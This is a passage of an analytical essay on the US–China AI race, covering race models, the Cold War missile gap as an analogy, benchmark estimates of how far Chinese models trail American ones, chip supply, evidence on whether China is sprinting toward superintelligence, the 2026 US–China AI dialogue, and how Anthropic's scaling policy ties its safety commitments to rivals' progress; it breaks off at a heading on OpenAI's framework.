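Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow safety to improve over time in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They find that firms have more trouble keeping to a safe pace when each can hide its latest capabilities until it deploys them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, secrecy could reduce risk because each team chose its level of safety once and could not reward a rival's restraint. Firms that interact repeatedly can reward restraint, but only if they can see what their rivals are doing.

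### The missile race as an example

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race to illustrate the danger of private information when the gap between rivals is large. In their account, the Air Force's estimates persuaded the United States that it was far behind, so it took risks, as weak states do in their model. They suggest the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing what it had.

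The example does not fit the model well. In the private case, a state takes risks because its own capability is low. American capability was high, and the government knew what missiles it had but was mistaken about the Soviet Union. The safety rule for a fully decisive race with private information, x/(1 + η), does not contain μ, so a government would choose the same level of safety even if it came to think that states in general might be much stronger than it had supposed.

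The illustration with a known gap comes closer. Suppose a state is 0.6 ahead but believes it is 0.6 behind. With η = 0.9, it would choose the laggard's safety level of 0.07 and win, with a 93 per cent chance of disaster. But a laggard in that model expects to lose, whereas American officials expected to catch up. Stafford and colleagues' model fits their beliefs better, because its laggard is behind a bitter enemy but close enough to catch up. The Gaither panel's willingness to take some risk to have missiles sooner is the kind of behaviour this model predicts.

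The models concern accidents in developing or deploying a new technology, and Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish such races from contests to build more of an existing weapon. Yet they measure the American response partly by the thousand or so missiles the United States had by 1965. The main danger of those missiles was war, and the government ordered many of them after learning that the Soviet force was small.

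Their example of the space race fits better, because the information was true. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite. The launch showed that the Soviet Union was ahead, and the United States hurried. Its attempt to launch a satellite in December 1957 failed, but another succeeded the following month. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

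## How well a rival's AI progress can be measured

In the formal race models, a state knows either exactly how close its rival is or only the range of possibilities. Governments and companies that follow AI know something in between. They can test most of the models a rival releases, but they cannot see the ones it keeps private or is still training. In 2026, published claims put the leading Chinese models anywhere from two months to a year behind the best American ones.

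### Estimates of the lag

Most estimates start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. The research institute Epoch AI combines many of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to compare closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its other findings, including some on narrower skills.

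*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how well models can attack computer systems. It tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, from the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4 Pro on a wider range of skills. The newest figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (late November 2026). It is partly a forecast, because it assumes that American companies will make their models harder to copy.

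| Date or period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI: Chinese against American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI: open against closed models | 3 months on average |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI: open against closed models | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| May 2026 | CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, five fields | About 8 months |
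| July 2026 | AISI: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI: open against closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI: GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware: Chinese against Western models | Up to 9 months |

These estimates differ on the size of the lag, but they all put the United States ahead. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. In 1960, American intelligence agencies were wrong about which side had more missiles, a much worse mistake than confusing a four-month lag with an eight-month one.

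The estimates also differ on whether the lag is growing. By AISI's tests it had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025, while Epoch's open-weight lag had grown slightly. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation that the best Chinese model trailed by 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That figure comes from a single benchmark, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware reported that on a different index the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 per cent. Some of that gap comes from a recent change in how the index is compiled.

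### Why an open-weight lag is not a US–China lag

Tom's Hardware draws conclusions about Chinese models from a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The two groups only partly overlap. OpenAI, Google and Meta have published the weights of some models, and Alibaba has kept the weights of some Qwen models private.

Epoch's average lag is 3 months for open models and 7 months for Chinese ones over much the same years. Some of the difference may come from how Epoch calculated the averages, but American companies also made some of the best open models of the period. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes Meta's Llama-3-405B as the open model that reached GPT-4's level, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4.

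By 2026 most of the best open models were Chinese, so the open-weight lag had become a better guide to China's position. It would stop being a good guide if the leading Chinese companies kept their weights private, because the lag would then grow even though China's capabilities had not declined. AISI measures the lag to learn how long defenders have before anyone can run a model with today's best hacking skills and no safeguards, and for that purpose the developer's nationality hardly matters.

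### Turning points into months

Analysts convert a gap in index points into time by dividing it by the rate at which the best score rises. That rate has been about 15 points a year since 2024, though Epoch AI now puts it at 14. At 15 points a year, a model 5 points behind is 4 months behind. If the measured gap is off by 2 points, the true gap could be 3 points (2.4 months) or 7 points (5.6 months).

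An error of 2 points is modest compared with the uncertainty in some models' scores. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a score of 151.6, with an error band from 148.4 to 159.3. At 15 points a year, that band covers almost nine months of progress. Some of the error cancels out when two models take the same tests, so Epoch can measure the gap between them more precisely than either score. It put the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 at 8 points, with a range of 7 to 11.

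Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Before then it rose roughly 8 points a year, so a gap of 5 points would have meant a lag of seven and a half months. At the faster rate the same gap means a shorter lag, so a country can fall further behind in points while its lag in months shrinks.

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag also depends on a generous rule. Epoch repeatedly resamples its data and recalculates the scores, and it counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. Noisier data make the lag look shorter, because a weaker model then comes out ahead by chance more often. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. At 15 points a year, an 8-point gap is a lag of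 slightly more than that.

New models also arrive in jumps, so a lag, the time since a leader was at a rival's current level, does not predict how long the rival would need to catch up. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level. By then the best closed model scored 60.

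### One model, several lags

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models depended on the tests used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it was about as capable as American models released two months before it. CAISI ran a different set and found it closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. AISI's cyber tests put the gap at about five months on short tasks and more than seven on a simulated attack on a company's network.

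CAISI uses a method from the scoring of school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' successes and failures. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

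The individual results show how DeepSeek could honestly claim a much smaller gap. On problems from a 2024 mathematics contest for high-school students, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent, so the test can no longer show which model is better. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for it. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. These are good reasons to trust the eight-month estimate more than the two-month one. *How far behind are open models?* also supports the longer estimate, finding that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that ratio applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the real gap would be close to CAISI's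 eight.

CAISI, however, has a stake in the race it assesses, as the Air Force did in the missile gap. It describes its work as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Its interest is less clear than the Air Force's, because a large American lead would suggest that policy was working, while a small one would justify spending more. CAISI improves on the Cold War arrangement in one respect, because it gives both sides' models the same tasks, whereas a National Intelligence Estimate leaves out American forces.

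Tests can also make the lag look longer than it is. People who run private benchmarks on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions away from the developer. *How far behind are open models?* warns that these hosts may run the models badly. To guard against this, CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own rented chips and checked that its setup could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not spend time finding the best way to use them.

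### Scoring a model at home

That last problem affects a country's own models as well. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes a puzzle to the model and keeps track of what it has done, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other companies' models. But the higher score may matter more to someone who wants to know what a rival can do, since the rival will use its own tools.

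METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, has a similar difficulty with its time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In June 2026 it published three different horizons for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and said the figures were not robust. It had already warned that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. It will not be able to measure Chinese models any more precisely than American ones.

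### Chips, power and people

An outsider can also look at the compute that training a model requires, meaning chips and the time they run. Satellites can photograph data centers, and a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and an outsider cannot tell which from photographs or electricity bills.

Compute is also a poor guide to a model's quality. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much compute to train V4 Pro as OpenAI used for GPT-5, the model CAISI found most similar to it. DeepSeek also used less than half as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and V4 Pro is far better than GPT-4. Developers learn to get more from each chip, so an analyst who assumed that a rival needed as much compute as the leader once did would expect it to catch up later than it does.

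Epoch rates its compute estimates for most Chinese open models as likely or confident, but those for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 as speculative. Its estimates are more certain when a company publishes its methods, and the leading American companies mostly do not.

Export controls make chips harder to count. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented them in data centers elsewhere in Asia, where a count of chips inside China would miss them. The Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on renting. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that Z.ai then delayed releases for lack of chips, and that data centers in the region had spare capacity. If so, renting had mattered a good deal, and estimates based only on chips in China would have been too low.

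Researchers are easier to count, but the counts are harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's yearly AI Index, reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. The fall suggests that the American advantage in talent is shrinking, but it does not show when that would affect a model. Belfield's advice to watch for scientists who stop publishing is less useful than it was in 1940, because industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, according to Scientific American, and companies keep their methods private for ordinary commercial reasons.

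Unreleased models are the hardest to assess. Epoch notes that leading closed companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or business reasons, so its comparison may understate the American lead. Chinese companies could be doing the same. A secret government project would not appear in any of these measurements, and benchmarks cannot show whether China wants one.

### DeepSeek and Kimi

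In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons step by step before answering, four months after OpenAI released its first model of this kind. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI still needed so many chips. DeepSeek had put the cost of training R1's predecessor at $5.6 million, which covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and failed experiments. Many commentators contrasted this figure with American spending. They were comparing unlike things, as people did in the missile gap when they compared possible Soviet forces with planned American ones.

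Later evidence supports a more modest view of R1. On Epoch's index, even the improved version that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored slightly below OpenAI's o1, released the previous December, and 5 points below the best American model at the time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* concludes that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but did not catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too sweeping, but they contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of such work.

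R1 shocked investors partly because they had underestimated Chinese companies, and some observers then overestimated them. Scientific American reported that the AI Index for 2025 found the American lead in model quality had disappeared. Halperin and Stone saw a similar pattern in American views of the Soviet Union, where disbelief in a breakthrough gave way to exaggerated fear of what would follow.

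The same thing happened faster with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing tests of how well models build the visible parts of websites. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that the published benchmarks, taken at face value, put K3 level with American models that were 7 to 49 days older.

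On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported, by contrast, that K3 trailed the best American models in cyber skills. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The test covered only cyber skills, and K3's overall score has a wide margin of error because it rests on one benchmark. Axios and the testers could both be right about the skills they looked at, but it was a mistake to treat web design as a measure of the whole race.

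The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the unevenness may come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. If they do rely on it, their lag reflects their access to American models as well as their own ability, and they can follow closely without being able to overtake. Forecasters underestimated Soviet progress toward a first atomic bomb when they allowed too little for what spies could copy.

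### Huawei's chips

Estimates of Chinese chip production have differed more than estimates of Chinese models. Huawei makes the Ascend, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Cloutier and colleagues work, estimated several times as many.

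Estimates of Huawei's chip output depended on things outsiders could hardly see, such as how many working chips Chinese factories made and how many foreign parts Huawei had stockpiled. Whether the stockpile counts as production can change the total a great deal. Huawei does not publish the number, so the later evidence is indirect. DeepSeek has been adapting its software to run on Ascend chips, and Bloomberg Intelligence credits part of China's progress to getting more out of Chinese hardware. But if Z.ai delayed its models when it could rent fewer foreign chips, Huawei's were not yet plentiful or good enough to replace them. The higher estimate could still be right, since a large number of weaker chips might not have helped Z.ai much.

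### Compared with counting missiles

Some of this evidence is better than what American analysts had in 1960. They never had a Soviet missile to test, but CAISI can download a Chinese model within days of its release and give it the same tasks as an American one. The fourfold disagreement over V4 Pro is also much smaller than the error in the February 1960 missile forecast, which was at least 35 times too high.

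Once satellites could photograph launch sites, analysts could count a rival's missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about which is stronger. A government can also run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. Even a perfect test of one copy would not show how many copies a rival could run, because the number of chips it has is also uncertain.

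Estimates of AI progress also go out of date much faster than estimates of Soviet forces did. In September 1961 analysts could forecast the Soviet force almost two years ahead from visible construction. CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, but by May 2026 it rated DeepSeek V4 Pro higher. In July CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, had probably been the best open model when it appeared. By the end of July, Kimi K3 had beaten GLM-5.2 on cyber tests.

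A report that takes months to write may describe models that are no longer leading. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, put China 3 to 12 months behind in a 2026 report that the Chinese news site Huxiu summarised in September (虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026)). Its comparison used Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, which their makers had released in January and February and had since replaced more than once. The report recommends that the Commerce Department publish an assessment within 72 hours of any major release. The joint British and American test of K3 took seven days and covered only one field, so an assessment made in three days would rest on even less evidence.

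## Whether China is racing to build superintelligence

Tests of Chinese models measure China's technical ability, but they cannot show whether its government has decided to build superintelligence. People also use the word "race" for different things. Chinese and American companies compete to make better models, and both governments want their country to lead in AI. A race to superintelligence would also require a government that has decided to get there first and is concentrating money and chips on doing so. Katzke and Futerman (2024) wrote in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the dangers of such a race, that even in Washington the dominant aim was still a general technological lead over China. A country can pursue that aim without a superintelligence project.

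### The case that a race is under way

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He expected that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI and then compete by building power plants and chip factories faster than the United States and by stealing American methods. Because he was forecasting a decision that Chinese leaders had yet to make, the lack of a Chinese crash program in 2024 does not refute his forecast.

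Aschenbrenner also thought a large American lead would be safer, because the United States could use part of it to work on alignment and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he assumed both that China would not go to war to prevent such a lead and that Washington would treat safety rules as an important goal.

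Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive advantage. This would take a way to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent and a sudden leap in military power, since other states could keep up with gradual progress. The second is that governments know this and act rationally on it. Katzke and Futerman argue that, under these same assumptions, racing would be very dangerous, because a rival that held them would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The assumptions also suggest looking at whether China's leaders expect a decisive advantage, since they have little reason to sprint if they do not.

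In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of its members, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The Commission's report gave little evidence for this claim, and the journalist Garrison Lovely soon criticised its lack of references. Compton had also called for a faster program without evidence of what the rival was doing, but he was writing in wartime about a country that outsiders could hardly visit. The Commission could have consulted extensive published Chinese material.

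The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on its cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes, and its first line says that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. But the race it describes is mostly for markets, and the plan concentrates on building data centers and getting other countries to adopt American technology. Some officials responsible for AI doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said that the belief that it would arrive soon had been "effectively proven wrong".

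The best evidence for a race comes from statements by China's government and the heads of its AI companies. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's leading body, called for attention to the development of general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point on the way to superintelligence. NBC News reported the following month that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed.

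These statements do not show that the Chinese state is racing, but there is still reason for concern. Chinese companies have skilled researchers and models only months behind the best, and the Communist Party has great power over these companies. If its leaders decided to race, they could quickly turn a commercial effort into a national one, and foreigners might learn of it late. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard in roughly this position takes risks.

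### Who tells the story of the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has written that the story of an AI race between the US and China is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay for The Wire China, he calls the story powerful but misleading, and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In April 2026 he and three co-authors published *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies have used the story to influence American policy.

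One of the co-authors sets out much of their evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. At the time he headed Scale AI, which was selling its services to the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

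These people gained from the belief in a race, as the Air Force gained from the missile gap, and Altman's claim seems to have been false. But people can profit from a belief and still be right. The companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling them. Since the belief in a race is used to support opposite policies, it is unlikely to be the work of a single lobby.

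Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase "almost entirely constructed" is too strong for another reason. Transformer itself traces American fears to the State Council's 2017 plan, which did state a real ambition, though for AI in general. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing by He and Heeks, puts more weight on officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security. They would probably worry about a rival with strong AI companies even if no company encouraged them to.

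### Chinese plans, money and chips

Transformer argues that China's official plans suggest it is not racing to build superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, partly to help the economy cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 uses cautious language, saying that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed the world gradually and did not give lasting dominance to whoever had them first.

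Translation could also lead Americans to hear more ambition in Chinese statements than the speakers intended. The Chinese term for AGI means something closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a Chinese official who uses it may mean a tool with many uses rather than a machine that outperforms people.

A government hiding a crash program could still publish plans like these as cover. But ministries, provinces and companies act on such plans, so if China wanted to concentrate its resources on one project, telling thousands of organisations to spread AI through factories and hospitals would draw some of those resources away.

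The spending comparison in Transformer is weaker. It compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Zhipu is a start-up, and large companies such as Alibaba can fund AI from their other businesses, so the comparison probably understates the Chinese effort. Belfield's threshold for a sprint, 0.4 per cent of national output, would be about $75 billion a year for China. American companies spend several times that on data centers, much of it to serve customers, so high spending on AI does not prove that a country is sprinting, which depends on how much goes into one project with one goal.

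Chips limit China more than money does. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. The estimate covers new production by one company and leaves out chips that China has imported, stockpiled or rented abroad. Hudson cites it to argue for keeping export controls, so it has reason to stress their importance. But executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also called the shortage of advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions.

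The shortage of advanced chips may explain why some Chinese researchers favour other routes. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute in Beijing for general AI, doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI and thinks an AI must be able to act in the physical world. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, says that Chinese developers are racing to make AI efficient, widely used and physically useful. These goals make sense for a country with few of these chips and a lot of industry.

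A government determined to reach superintelligence first would have a strong reason to concentrate its chips in one place, especially if they were scarce, as China's are. According to Transformer, China has made no concerted move to do so. This is probably the strongest current evidence against a state-led sprint, because it concerns what the government has done.

### What a secret sprint would look like

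Matthew Rendall and his two co-authors conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they add that China is not obviously acting like a racer "at any rate in public". The public record would look much the same if China had a secret program.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would probably be too large for a country to hide. The Soviet Union hid the scale of the largest biological weapons program ever for well over a decade, which gives some reason for doubt. But a superintelligence project would need far more electricity and equipment, which satellites can see. Katzke and Futerman also expect such a project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but the same data centers can do both kinds of work, so it could look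 like ordinary commercial growth.

Some signs would be harder to hide. The government would probably stop companies from publishing their best models, since American rivals can study them, but Chinese companies were still releasing strong open-weight models in the second half of 2026. Leading researchers might also leave their companies, and chips might disappear from the commercial market. Z.ai reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. American export rules are enough to explain that shortage, but a state project taking the chips could also have caused it.

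The lack of clear signs is strong evidence against a large Chinese sprint, but much weaker evidence against a small team preparing for one, which would be easier to miss. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is sprinting, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing no clear signs if it is not. If a large sprint would go unnoticed only a third of the time, seeing no signs should lower the analyst's estimate to about 8 per cent. If a small, early project would go unnoticed 80 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 17 per cent. In 1960, when nobody could find the Soviet launch sites, the Air Force and the Army disagreed over much the same question of how reassuring a lack of signs should be.

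### How the United States looks from China

Chinese analysts have a similar problem judging whether America is racing to build superintelligence. The American government says it is in a race, an official commission has asked for a new Manhattan Project, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing AGI. Someone in Beijing who took this at face value could easily conclude that the American state had decided to build superintelligence first.

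American chip policy suggests something less organised. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*. The next month it began to consider licences for advanced chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. A government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to build it. But the administration tightened other rules in November 2026, so a Chinese analyst could find evidence for either view.

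There is little direct evidence that Chinese observers overestimate the United States. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes American talk of existential risk as partly strategic positioning that makes American companies seem indispensable. This may overestimate how calculated American policy is, since many of the researchers who voice these fears have held them for years. Chinese observers may, however, underestimate American capabilities. When the Chinese site Huxiu summarised an American report on the AI competition in September, its headline presented the report as a rare admission of lost ground. Two articles cannot represent Chinese opinion, and officials may not share the views that journalists and academics publish.

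Rendall and his co-authors think the greater danger is that the American story will persuade China to start racing. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather that nobody raced but will race if it expects the other to. They point out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which gives China a reason to worry. When the Action Plan came out during an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This shows some effect on the Chinese debate, but not on the government's decisions. The 2026 five-year plan mentions general AI, but that is not good evidence of an effect on the government's decisions either, because the Politburo had taken an interest in the subject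 two years before the Action Plan.

### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump said Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not mean that the two governments agreed to discuss superintelligence in the technical sense.

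Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a 10 November speech that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Such exchanges could help each side judge how seriously the other takes the risks before anything goes wrong, while the incident channel would help only afterwards.

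Six days later the United States announced new controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen, and that China threatened countermeasures. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

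Bessent described the most specific result, saying afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside a more general account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which quoted Xi on preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. The new understanding extends one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers how armies use AI but does not limit what either country may build.

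The incident channel was still unfinished on the day of the meeting, when Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides were due to settle its details in the following days. The article also reported that Trump had told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

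One would expect Xi's appeals for human control from a government that feared a race to superintelligence, but also from one that was behind and wanted the leading country to slow down, so they are little evidence of which describes China. Nothing the two leaders announced would require either country to disclose how many chips it has or what it is training on them.

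## Where beliefs about rivals enter AI safety decisions

AI companies also have to estimate what their rivals are doing. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions each capability calls for. In both frameworks, the precautions can depend on what competitors do, which makes estimates of rivals part of the companies' safety rules.

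### Anthropic's lead clause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this with promises that depend on what competitors do. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says the reason is that if one careful company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this has not yet happened.

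The most important new promise applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can. The obligation lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

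A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet build its own successor, so the clause has probably never applied.

The clause sets a higher standard of proof for starting a delay than for ending one. Anthropic needs clear evidence of what every competitor will not do before it starts a delay, but it can end one once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Doubt about rivals therefore always counts against delay, much as Groves's doubts about Germany counted against accepting that there was no German bomb. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether the clause applies and will have to use its best judgment.

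Another clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. The company would escape this obligation if it underestimated how careful its rivals are.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could force a very burdensome response or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise its promises and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding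 itself to pause alone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the old text had clearly read as unconditional, which made the change "massive". The commenter has a point about how people read the policy, but Anthropic's freedom to revise the promise made it weaker than it sounded.

Readers of version 3.0 also asked whether Anthropic could still pause when no clause required it. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could pause whenever it considered it appropriate.

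### OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards

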